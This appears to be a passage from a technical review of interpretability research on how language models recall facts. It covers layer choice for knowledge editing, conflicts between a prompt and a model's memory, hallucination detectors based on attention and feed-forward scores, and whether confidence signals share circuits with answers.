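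Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds at any stage the subject's vectors must pass through, even if the fact is not stored there. They ran no edits to test this. Their proposal would explain why edits work at several early layers, but ROME succeeded in GPT-J even at layer 25 of 28. If GPT-J finishes processing the subject early, as LLaMA and Qwen mostly do, layer 25 is not a necessary stage. The explanation based on overriding fits this case better, because the last token can still read the subject's vectors at that layer. A direct test would be to edit each fact both at layers on its path and at layers the path skips.

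*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests that tracing selects the wrong targets. In its analysis of CounterFact edits, tracing selected a larger share of the weights that extract an answer than of the weights that look up the fact. The paper argues that this makes edits less robust.

Recent work on editing often chooses layers by trial instead. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that one fixed layer per model and dataset works nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer reached 98.7% accuracy on CounterFact, and the best layer per fact reached 100%. On a set of biographies, the fixed layer reached 82.6%, the best layer per fact 89.0%, and the layer chosen by tracing 68.9%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested every window of four neighbouring layers on 500 facts to choose the layers for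 each of its four models, because earlier default layers did not transfer reliably between the models.

Tracing does slightly better in some other settings. With a different editing method in Gemma3, a model that also processes images, edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% in the last three layers, according to *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) corrected GPT-2 XL's judgements of whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. They raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 90.5% to 95.1% on one dataset by trying several layer windows that tracing suggested and by editing at the verb or object as well as the subject. Tracing helped narrow the search, but the gain also came from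 trying more settings and choosing the best, and they did not compare these with layers that tracing had ruled out.

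## Prompts that contradict what the model remembers

The experiments so far mostly used prompts that didn't contain the answer, so they tested memory much more than context. To test both at once, researchers write prompts that state a false fact and then ask about it. The model can copy the false answer from the prompt or recall the true one. Under a simple reading of the memory and routing hypothesis, attention should favour the copied answer and FFNs the remembered one.

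### "iPhone was developed by Google"

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) turned 10,000 facts from CounterFact into prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The copied answer is "Google" and the remembered one is "Apple". GPT-2 small preferred the copied answer in 96% of cases, and the larger Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

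To see which modules favoured which answer, they applied the logit lens to the output of every attention module and FFN at the last token, and computed

Margin = logit added to "Google" − logit added to "Apple"

In the first five layers of GPT-2 small, the margins were close to zero for both attention and FFNs. In the later layers, attention's margins were almost always larger than those of the FFNs. The late FFNs also favoured the copied answer, while attention in the last layer favoured the remembered one, with a margin of about −0.8. Under the simple reading, the late FFNs should favour the remembered answer and last-layer attention the copied one.

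Two heads in the last two layers supplied 33% and 37% of the support for the remembered answer. Both attend mainly to "Google" in the false statement and lower its logit, but they do little to raise the logit of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of remembered answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

They then strengthened these heads by multiplying the attention from the last token to "Google" by five. In GPT-2 small this meant changing two of 33,264 attention values, and the share of remembered answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia they changed three of 270,848 values, and the share rose from 30% to 50%. They chose five because it gave the most remembered answers of the four factors they tried.

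A model can give the remembered answer more often without recalling it more strongly. In an invented example, suppose the answer in the prompt, "Google", has a logit of 15 and the remembered answer, "Apple", has a logit of 14. A head that subtracts 2 from the logit for "Google" makes "Apple" the model's answer without changing the logit for "Apple".

The margins also count only what a module adds directly at the last token. If an FFN writes "Apple" into the residual stream at "iPhone" and an attention head later copies it to the last token, the margins attribute it to the head. There is some evidence that this happens, since the first FFN raised the logit of the remembered answer from 0.9 to 1.93 on average at the subject's position in the second sentence. Attention's larger margins therefore suggest that it determines which answer wins at the end of the prompt, but they don't show where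 the remembered answer came from.

### What held in the replication

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues and first found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model completes correctly when the prompt contains no false statement. Only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small met this condition, and 9,137 of those for Pythia. If the model hasn't stored the fact, no remembered answer competes with the copied one.

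After proper filtering, the main results held in both models. In GPT-2 small, attention's margins peaked at about 1.3 and those of the FFNs at about 0.7. A few heads again decided most of the contest, and they did so by raising or lowering the copied answer. Strengthening the same two heads raised the share of remembered answers from 5% to 46%. (Dotsinski and colleagues call this an ablation, but it makes the heads' effect stronger.)

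The results were weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Only one head strongly favoured the copied answer, and support for the remembered answer was spread over many heads. Switching off the head that favoured the copied answer, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the remembered answer, raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%. About half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer, so the logit lens may have missed important heads in earlier layers.

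Attention clearly carries context in a closely related model, Llama-3 8B. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave this model irrelevant statements instead of false ones. One prompt was "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was". The model answers "French" without the first sentence and "Japanese" with it. "Japanese" isn't in the prompt, so the model must have combined Honda's country with the kind of answer the question calls for.

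Using noise-based patching, they found that information from the irrelevant statement reached the last token from layer 17 onward. They then blocked attention to the statement in layers 17 and 24 only, which changed 465 of 1,000 answers based on the statement to answers based on the question. On average, the probability of the answer based on the statement fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when they intervened in two random layers. Blocking attention to the question instead changed 225 of 1,000 answers that had been based on the question. The influence of context can therefore depend heavily on attention even in a model where nobody has found a few heads that control it.

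### How much depends on the wording

Dotsinski and colleagues also changed the prompts for GPT-2 small. They replaced "Redefine" with other words, or turned the second sentence into a question such as "What company developed iPhone?". Among the prompts that the model completed with one of the two answers, these shares went to the remembered one:

| Prompt | Normal run | Two heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
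| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question had about as large an effect as strengthening the two heads. Much of the copied answer's advantage in the original prompts therefore came from repetition, since the model could finish the same sentence the same way. The 94% excludes more than 1,300 of the 4,329 questions, which got neither answer when the heads were strengthened. Including them lowers the remembered answer's share to about 64%. One would expect this result if the heads suppress copying without supplying the fact.

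Over half of the original prompts for GPT-2 small were about vehicles or computers, whose product names often contain the right answer. The model could copy "Honda" from "Honda Aviator" without remembering anything. When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two heads, the remembered answer won only in these two categories and in a third, "Internet and Telecom".

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found a similar sensitivity to wording across 31 models. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer a higher probability (rank correlation 0.53). But in Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question moved that probability by up to 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80. Putting 128 tokens of unrelated prose between the false statement and the question raised the share of copied answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but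 lowered it in some Qwen3 and Ministral models.

When the prompt contained no conflicting answer, the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so a copied answer on those prompts doesn't show how the model weighs context against memory.

A model's certainty seems to matter less when the prompt states the false fact plainly. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single source at least 94% of the time, even for facts they were highly certain of.

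The roles of individual heads may be just as unstable. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which heads that favoured context and heads that favoured memory could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. A list of "context heads" and "memory heads" therefore needs testing on more than one kind of prompt.

### Where the model reads a fact stated in the prompt

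When GPT-2 XL recalls a fact from its weights, attention extracts the answer from the end of the subject's name. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested whether a fact stated in the prompt is retrieved the same way. The first prompt was "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", followed by the beginning of an answer, "Your dog's name is". The second prompt had "Rocky" instead of "Pepper". Jumle copied the residual stream at one token from the first run into the second and measured how much of the logit difference between the names this restored.

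Copying the vector at "Pepper" recovered the whole difference up to the late layers, while copying the vector at "dog" in the question recovered nothing at any layer. In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, the recovery from "Pepper" dropped sharply at layer 19. In the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it stayed complete until the last few layers.

Part of this result is true by construction. The two prompts differ only in the dog's name, so restoring that position before the first layer has to restore everything. The first "dog" comes before the name and can't contain it, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The result is informative because the name's position stays decisive for so long, and because the second "dog" did not receive a copy of the name, although it could have.

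The answer to a stored fact is not in the prompt, so the model has to build it up at the subject. An answer stated in the prompt can stay at its own position until the model uses it. Ortu and colleagues saw the same contrast in GPT-2 small, where the copied answer was strongest at its own position in the early layers and the remembered one at the subject.

Jumle also blocked attention from the answer position in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Blocking attention to "dog" had no effect in any five-layer window. Blocking attention to "Pepper" removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but only in the last window, layers 23 to 27. Jumle attributes the rest to other tokens that pass the name on.

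The test covers only seven facts and two small models, and the patches replaced the whole residual stream, so they do not separate the effects of attention from those of FFNs. The test also involves no conflict between the prompt and the model's memory, since neither model has any memory of the user's dog.

### Following the prompt and being right

With a false statement in the prompt, a model can be right by ignoring it. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, give the example of a text that dates Google's founding to 2001, when the true year is 1998. Adding the case of an accurate text gives four possibilities:

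| Year in the prompt | Answer | Follows the prompt | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2001 | Yes | No |
| 2001 | 1998 | No | Yes |
| 1998 | 1998 | Yes | Yes |
| 1998 | 2001 | No | No |

Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, built a dataset called Fakepedia in which following the prompt always means giving a false answer. They started from facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, replaced each answer with one to which the model assigns very low probability, and had GPT-3.5 write a convincing paragraph based on the false fact. One paragraph describes iOS 8 as a Nintendo product. After filtering, 6,090 paragraphs remained, and 96 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand implied the false fact.

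Models of the time differed widely on this test. When given two options and told to rely only on the paragraph, Mistral-7B chose the paragraph's answer 92% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 28% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-4 Turbo chose it 1% of the time.

Monea and colleagues then changed causal tracing in two ways to look for the source of the difference inside GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-7B. They replaced the subject's tokens with a special end-of-text token rather than adding noise, because they found that results depended heavily on the amount of noise. They also restored the clean FFN outputs of all layers together, one token at a time, and did the same separately for the attention outputs and the hidden states. This produced a restoration score for each token and type of activation.

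Restoring groups avoids adding up single-layer effects that interact, and it reduced the number of runs by a factor of 48 in GPT-2 XL. However, the scores give no information about individual layers.

In both models, restoring the FFNs at the subject's last token had a large effect when the model ignored the paragraph. When it followed the paragraph, no single group of components stood out. These results fit earlier evidence that FFNs at this position help recall facts, and suggest that following a text involves many parts of the network.

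Monea and colleagues trained a classifier based on decision trees to predict which kind of answer GPT-2 XL had given. They sorted the tokens into six groups by position, such as the last token of the subject and the last token of the prompt, and used three scores for each group, for a total of 18 features. They trained the classifier on 80% of 4,000 examples and tested it on the rest. The model's answer followed the paragraph in half of the 4,000. The classifier was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for one that used only the answer's probabilities in the clean and corrupted runs, so the restoration scores add a good deal of information.

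The FFN score at the subject's last token was the most useful feature, with 23.4% of the total importance, almost twice as much as the next feature. Monea and colleagues restored the FFNs of all 48 layers at once, so this result identifies a position in the prompt. It cannot show that only a few layers matter, although they describe it as evidence about a few FFNs.

The 92.8% accuracy comes from one model and one dataset, and the same fact can appear in several Fakepedia paragraphs with different false answers. Accuracy could be lower on new subjects or ordinary documents. The classifier detects whether an answer ignores the paragraph, whereas Bu and colleagues use DUD to try to predict whether an answer is wrong. On Fakepedia, the answers the classifier flags include all the true ones. If the paragraphs were accurate, the flagged answers would probably be wrong.

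### Separate scores for retrieved text and stored knowledge

Retrieval-augmented generation systems look up documents and add them to the prompt, usually to make the model's output accurate. Models still sometimes contradict these documents or add claims that the documents do not support. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to detect such errors by scoring attention and FFNs separately.

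Their context score for an attention head takes three steps:

1. Find the 10% of retrieved tokens to which the head attends most while the model writes a word.
2. Average the last-layer vectors of those tokens.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the last-layer vector at the current position.

Their knowledge score measures how much an FFN changes the model's prediction. They use the logit lens to get word probabilities just before and just after the FFN, then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. The final detector combines the scores of selected heads and late FFNs:

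Error score = α × (sum of knowledge scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had higher average context scores in faithful responses than in unfaithful ones. Late FFNs had higher knowledge scores in the unfaithful ones. Sun and colleagues also added noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy and amplified the late FFNs. This affected the likelihood of faithful responses more than doing the same to other heads and FFNs.

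They tested the detector on two datasets of responses to retrieved or supplied text, RAGTruth and Dolly. These are the AUROCs for the better of its two versions and for the best competing method:

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best other | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
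| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The scores are useful for detection, but they don't reliably measure what their names suggest. An FFN gets a high knowledge score if it amplifies a word that attention has just copied from a document, because this changes the prediction, even though the FFN may have recalled nothing. The context score has a similar problem, because two last-layer vectors can be alike for reasons unrelated to whether the model used the document. Sun and colleagues themselves call the scores intuitive proxies.

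Later work raises related objections. *LUMINA* (2025) points out that nobody had checked whether such scores measure the use of context and knowledge, and that the method requires choosing heads and layers. It makes the same criticism of a variant, *SEReDeEP* (2025), which replaces the original scores with ones based on semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning. According to *FACTUM* (2026), the context score also mixes attention to evidence with attention to instructions and to the first token.

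Another successor, *InterpDetect* (2025), computes both scores from Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, to find the unsupported passages in a response. It again links errors to low use of context and high reliance on stored knowledge, but its detector performs worse than large models at the same task. *AggTruth* (2025), also a successor, drops the stored-knowledge score and uses only the attention from new tokens to the supplied passage.

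Hajji and colleagues tested attention-based measures on six models and found that attention to the input was better suited to detecting answers that contradict the prompt. Semantic entropy detected false answers from memory well but generally failed on these contradictions, since a model can contradict a document in the same way every time.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, reject the two-way split between context and FFNs and instead divide each word's probability among seven sources: the question, the retrieved text, earlier words of the response, the current token, the FFNs, the final normalisation step and the initial embedding. They average the shares by part of speech. For example, an unusually large share from the normalisation step for nouns can indicate an error. A detector with only a context score and an FFN score would miss this signal.

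### When attention reduces recall in the FFNs

The most direct evidence against a clean division of labour comes from models that process both text and images. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave such models a false written statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked about the same subject, either by name or with a picture. With pictures, the models often gave the answer they remembered instead of the one in the statement. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% when it showed a picture. The gap was small or absent for some other questions, such as birth years, and for the larger Gemma-3-27B.

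To explain the gap, they intervened in three models on the questions where it was largest. Removing FFN outputs at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time, moved answers towards the false statement when the prompt showed the subject in a picture, but changed little when it gave the name. So the FFNs seemed to supply the remembered answer for pictures but not for names, although FFNs recall facts in both cases when the prompt doesn't contradict them.

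Paraselli and colleagues next stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. The models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer with names, but only slightly with pictures. When the researchers repeated the test while holding the FFN outputs at the subject's tokens at their values from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. Attention to the false statement therefore affected the answer largely by changing those FFN outputs.

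They conclude that attention suppresses recall in the FFNs. Their measure compares the probabilities of the two answers, so the FFNs could have been adding the false answer rather than holding back the true one. But removing the FFNs had little effect when the prompt gave a name, whereas it should have made the false answer less likely if they were adding it.

Pictures seem to escape this suppression because the model needs more layers to recognise them. When the researchers fed the picture's vectors from a late layer back into the first layer, the share of remembered answers fell nearly to the level for names. This is compatible with Jumle's finding that the subject's position holds no copy of a stated fact, because attention can change what the FFNs recall there without bringing in the new answer.

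Late attention heads also help choose between answers when the prompt does not contradict what the model remembers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied four models that had learned two conflicting versions of the same fact. In all four, the conflict appeared in a subset of attention heads in the last few layers. The heads that help choose between conflicting answers are therefore not necessarily specialized for reading the prompt.

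Conflict prompts therefore only loosely separate the roles of attention and FFNs. Attention has to bring the prompt's answer to the end of the text, and FFNs at the subject do much of the recall that competes with it. But attention can also suppress the copied answer or weaken recall, and late FFNs can strengthen a word that came from the prompt. A high score for either component therefore doesn't prove whether the model followed the prompt or relied on memory.

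## Whether confidence comes from the same components as the answer

In *SCIURus*, Teplica et al. asked whether a model's confidence comes from the components that produce the answer or from separate ones. They call the first possibility the shared circuits hypothesis, where a circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together. Methods like that of Bu and colleagues predict errors from module profiles, which measure each module's effect on the answer. If separate components compute confidence, these profiles could miss them.

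### A probe for whether the model knows the answer

Teplica et al. did not use the probability of the answer's tokens to measure confidence, because this probability also falls when a model is sure of the content but could word it in several ways. They trained a probe in three steps:

1. The model answers each question 32 times, with random sampling.
2. The researchers count how many of the answers contain a correct one.
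3. A linear (logistic) classifier takes the last layer's output at the question's final token and learns to predict the share of correct answers.

If the model gets a question right 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47. The probe uses the model's state before the first word of the answer, so its output can't depend on which answer the model then samples.

The study covered eight models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. It used five datasets, most of which mainly test factual recall: TriviaQA, WebQuestions, CounterFact, MMLU and ARC. The researchers split ARC into two parts and used CounterFact only for tracing.

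### Do accuracy and confidence move together?

The researchers intervened on the model in three ways and checked whether the answer and the probe's output changed together.

For tracing, they used 100 CounterFact questions and set the embeddings of the subject's tokens to zero instead of adding noise. They then restored clean states one location at a time. If confidence comes from the same components as the answer, each location should have the same restoration score for the answer as for the probe's output. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, while the probe outputs 0.80 and 0.20. If restoring a state brings the probe's output halfway back, to 0.50, it should also bring the answer's probability halfway back, to 0.35.

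Next, they set the output of one attention or FFN module at a time to zero. The hypothesis predicts that accuracy will then fall by as much as the probe's output changes. They counted changes in either direction because severe damage to the model can raise the probe's confidence.

Large models often compensate for a single missing module, so the researchers also removed random sets of modules, giving each module a 20% chance of removal. One linear regression estimated each module's contribution to accuracy, and another estimated its contribution to the probe's output. The two sets of coefficients should then be correlated.

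| Intervention | R² | Better than chance (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring clean states | Above 0.6 in most cases | 403 of 414 pairs of model and question |
| Removing one module | −0.81 to 0.93 | 36 of 38 pairs of model and dataset |
| Removing random sets | 0.06 to 0.53 | 31 of 32 pairs of model and dataset |

R² is the share of variation that a prediction explains. It is negative when the prediction does worse than always guessing the average. This can happen in the first two tests because they use a fixed formula. For single removals, Teplica et al. report a median of 0.33, but the 38 values in their appendix have a median of about 0.5.

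"Better than chance" is a weak standard here. It means the prediction fit better than it did after the researchers randomly shuffled the locations or layers. In six of the 38 pairs, R² was negative, yet all six passed this test with p-values of 0.001 or less because the shuffled versions fit even worse.

The random sets also give only moderate support. A module's estimated effect on accuracy explained between 6% and 53% of the variation in its estimated effect on confidence. Part of the mismatch may be noise, since the regression explained no more than 22% of the variation in accuracy in all but one pair.

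### Why shared locations are not a shared computation

Teplica et al. conclude that the components that produce confidence and those that produce the answer are largely, though not entirely, the same. But the same results could arise if separate components computed confidence from the recalled fact. For example, FFNs in the middle layers might recall a capital city, and a head in layer 30 might then measure how strongly that city stands out and write a confidence signal. Zeroing the subject would remove both the city and the signal, and restoring it would bring both back. Removing only that head would reveal its separate role, since confidence would change and accuracy would not. Even then, an R² computed over all modules could obscure this one exception, or another head could compensate for the removed one.

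The model might also have no confidence mechanism. The probe is not part of the model, and it takes as input the last layer's output, which the model also uses to choose its answer. Damage anywhere upstream can therefore change both measures. The probe was trained only on undamaged runs, so its output on a damaged run may mean little. Teplica et al. warn that zeroing an early or late FFN sometimes leaves the model unable to produce coherent text.

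One of their results fits this explanation. For Llama 2 13B on one part of ARC, the probe sorted questions into known and unknown with a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, which is about chance. Yet the single-removal test gave an R² of 0.84 for this model and dataset, the second-highest of the 38 pairs. The probe may still have ranked questions somewhat better than its accuracy suggests, but its output clearly can follow the model's accuracy when the model is damaged without being a good measure of confidence.

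*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that where researchers measure uncertainty limits what they can learn about it. For example, a probe on the last layer cannot show which module supplied the signal. The paper also distinguishes uncertainty, the spread of a model's predictions, from confidence, the model's belief that an answer is correct. The probe in *SCIURus* measures confidence in this sense, because it is trained to predict the share of correct answers.

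### Where the answer and the probe diverged

Teplica et al. report several cases in which the probability of the right answer and the probe's confidence score did not change together. When the model was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the state at "Google" made the right answer less likely than in the corrupted run but raised the probe's confidence score. This pattern was common when the answer appeared in the question. They suggest that the model has components that suppress copying from the prompt, like the heads in GPT-2 small that favour the wrong name.

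Attention also often carried the answer and the confidence information to the last token in different layers. Teplica et al. consider these differences small, and take that as a sign that the probe draws directly on the answer's circuit. But different layers have different heads, so the answer and the confidence information don't fully share at least this step. Interventions also generally affected the probe more than the answer.

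The tracing test excluded questions where the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less. In some cases where the model was confidently wrong, the probe seemed to follow the path of the wrong answer. Such cases would be especially informative because they can show whether confidence depends on how strongly the model recalls an answer or on whether the answer is true.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

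In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied two kinds of factual error in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong link between the two. It may also invent a birthplace for someone it has learned nothing about. The researchers classed an error as associated with the subject if blocking attention to the subject changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer.

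In Llama, corrupting states at the subject or at the last token had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers, and much weaker effects on unassociated errors. Existing detection methods identified unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93 and associated errors with an AUROC of 0.48–0.69. After it was trained to refuse, the model refused 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors and 33% of those that had led to associated errors.

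These results support a version of the shared circuits hypothesis in which the confidence signal is largely a by-product of recall. Such a signal can work well on a dataset where most errors come from missing knowledge, as 84% of Llama's errors did. A detector could therefore score well overall while missing most of the errors that come from a strong but false association.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) offer another kind of support in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They asked models that process images to choose between two answers, such as which of two patches has higher contrast. The sign of the difference between the two answers' logits gives the choice, and its size can serve as a measure of confidence. If a single noisy signal determines both, confidence should rise with the strength of the evidence when the model is right and fall with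 it when the model is wrong, because noise that causes an error on an easy image will usually push the difference only slightly past zero.

This pattern appeared in three visual tasks and one memory task, but not in complex visual reasoning. The finding supports a shared signal but doesn't establish shared components, because the logits alone cannot show which components produce the signal.

### Features for unfamiliar names

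The best evidence for dedicated signals comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which used sparse autoencoders to break each activation down into a few directions from a large set. In Gemma 2 models, one direction responded to names the model can recall facts about, such as "Michael Jordan", and another responded to unfamiliar names, such as "Michael Joordan". The same directions worked for players, films, songs and cities, so they do not encode any particular fact.

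Adding the "unfamiliar" direction at the end of the name made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question in a test on unknown subjects. This was an extreme change, since the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream. But removing the direction from the model's weights, which doesn't involve adding a large vector, greatly reduced refusals.

Adding the direction to a familiar name also made fact-extracting heads attend less to that name. The signal is therefore separate from the stored facts but can weaken their recall. The tests in *SCIURus* could count a component that writes such a signal as shared, because changing it would affect both accuracy and confidence.

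A model can also contain a clear signal without acting on it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly distinguishes made-up entities, such as the country "Norlandia", from real ones. It lowers the logits of words that begin a refusal, which pushes the model towards inventing an answer.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that decide whether a model answers at all. In ten models, they found a set of attention heads and FFNs that made up a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that favour answering tend to come earlier, while those that favour abstaining come later and are often too weak to change the outcome. The study distinguishes only answerable from unanswerable questions, so it does not cover wrong answers to answerable ones. It also does not test whether the same components recall facts.

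### Confidence that the model states

Studies of the confidence a model states in words give stronger evidence of a separate process. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer TriviaQA questions and then rate its confidence. Changing activations at the line break just after the answer changed the rating. The same interventions had no effect at the position just before the answer, which produces the answer's first word. Blocking attention showed that information moved from the answer to the line break in layers 22–28, and from there to the rating in layers 30–36.

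They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, and that this computation is distinct from producing the answer. But their experiments separate token positions, and the same heads and FFNs operate at every position, so both computations could still use the same components. The answer was also in the prompt when the model gave its rating, so the model could have based the rating on the answer's text without using the internal state that produced it.

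The paper also cites Stolfo and colleagues, who found neurons in the last FFN that regulate the model's confidence in its next token by changing the scale of a normalisation step. Scaling all logits down makes the probabilities more even without changing which token is most likely. These neurons are plausibly dedicated confidence components, though they adjust a signal that other parts of the model may have computed.

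Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, compared the components behind stated confidence with those behind factual recall in two models with about 3 billion parameters each. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high stated confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and traced which connections changed the confidence rating. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high ratings. The main components behind confidence were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across datasets, while the circuit for recalling facts ran through earlier layers.

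Zhao and colleagues argue that this result does not fit the shared circuits hypothesis if stated confidence faithfully reports the model's uncertainty. They searched only among wrong answers for which the confidence rating fell sharply when the correct answer was substituted, which favours components insensitive to correctness. Their findings also do not refute *SCIURus*, which measured confidence with a probe rather than asking the model to state it.

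A model's stated confidence and the accuracy a linear probe predicts seem to reflect different information. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a result by Miao and Ungar that the direction the probe uses to predict accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the one behind stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will later stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right.

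*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations in Gemma 3 27B just before a multiple-choice answer predicted both the model's stated confidence and a calibrated measure of its confidence. The activations predicted each measure largely independently of the other, so both may partly reflect a richer state that exists before the model answers.

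## Scoring attention and feed-forward modules separately for each answer

Teplica et al. trained their confidence probe on raw activations. Decoupled Update Dynamics (DUD), which Bu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, instead trains a probe on restoration scores. Causal tracing averages such scores over many facts to find where in the model recall happens. DUD computes a separate set of scores for each answer, in the hope that right and wrong answers produce different patterns.

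### From one answer to a profile

Once the model has answered a question, the procedure has four steps:

1. In the clean run, save the output of every attention module and FFN, and the probability of each token in the answer.
2. In the corrupted run, add Gaussian noise to the input embeddings and record the new probabilities.
3. In each patched run, put back one saved output, such as that of attention in layer 7, and compute its restoration score.
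4. Join the scores of all the modules into one list, the answer's profile.

A model with L layers has L attention modules and L FFNs, so the profile contains 2L numbers. For answers of several tokens, Bu and colleagues average over the tokens before they divide:

Score = average of [P(patched) − P(corrupted)] ÷ average of [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

Tokens that the noise barely affects therefore count for little. Suppose the answer is "New York", with these invented probabilities:

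| Token | Clean | Corrupted | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| "York" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

"York" is easy to predict after "New", even with a noisy prompt, so its total effect is small. The average total effect is 0.22 and the average change from the patch is −0.025, which gives a score of −0.11. Dividing token by token and then averaging would give −0.18, because the small denominator for "York" would inflate its score.

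For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, one profile takes 64 patched runs plus the clean and corrupted runs, 66 in all. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and needs 86. Bu and colleagues used 10,000 questions from each of four datasets, so each dataset takes 660,000 runs of the Llama model. Reusing the corrupted run's values for the layers below each patch could save about half the computation. Bu and colleagues list the delay from these runs as a limitation and hope to train a detector that captures the same signal with less computation.

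The third model was Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the datasets, SQuAD and HaluEval, supply a passage that contains the answer. For the other two, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the model had to answer from memory.

### Early dips in attention and late dips in FFNs

Most scores were negative on all four datasets. Attention had its lowest scores in layers 0 to 5, and FFNs had theirs in layers 20 to 28. Both dips were two to three times as deep for wrong answers as for right ones. In the middle layers, the scores of right answers rose to about zero or slightly above it, while those of wrong answers stayed between about −0.3 and −0.5. FFN scores were lower than attention scores there too.

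The dips also varied with the task. The early FFN scores fell further when the prompt included a passage, and the late FFN scores fell further when it didn't, especially on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. Bu and colleagues suggest that a long passage is hard for the early layers to encode, and that a model without a passage depends more on its late FFNs to recall facts.

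The second suggestion fits the memory and routing hypothesis, but the first does not fit well, because under that hypothesis a passage should mainly affect attention. The comparison is also confounded, because the prompts with passages are much longer, so the noise affects many more tokens, and the questions come from different datasets. Asking the same TriviaQA questions with and without their supporting documents would be a cleaner test.

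### Why restoring a clean output can hurt

A negative score means that the patch made the answer less likely. Such a score can be correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that a patch can push a model away from its clean behaviour as well as towards it. But the restoration still failed to recover the answer, so a low score cannot show that the module recalls a fact or reads the passage.

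Bu and colleagues attribute negative scores to the mismatch between the clean output and the noisy stream, and use the size of the score to measure fragility. They take a score near zero to mean that the model tolerates the mismatch and the answer depends on stable features, and a strongly negative score to mean that the answer depends on a balance that a single change can upset.

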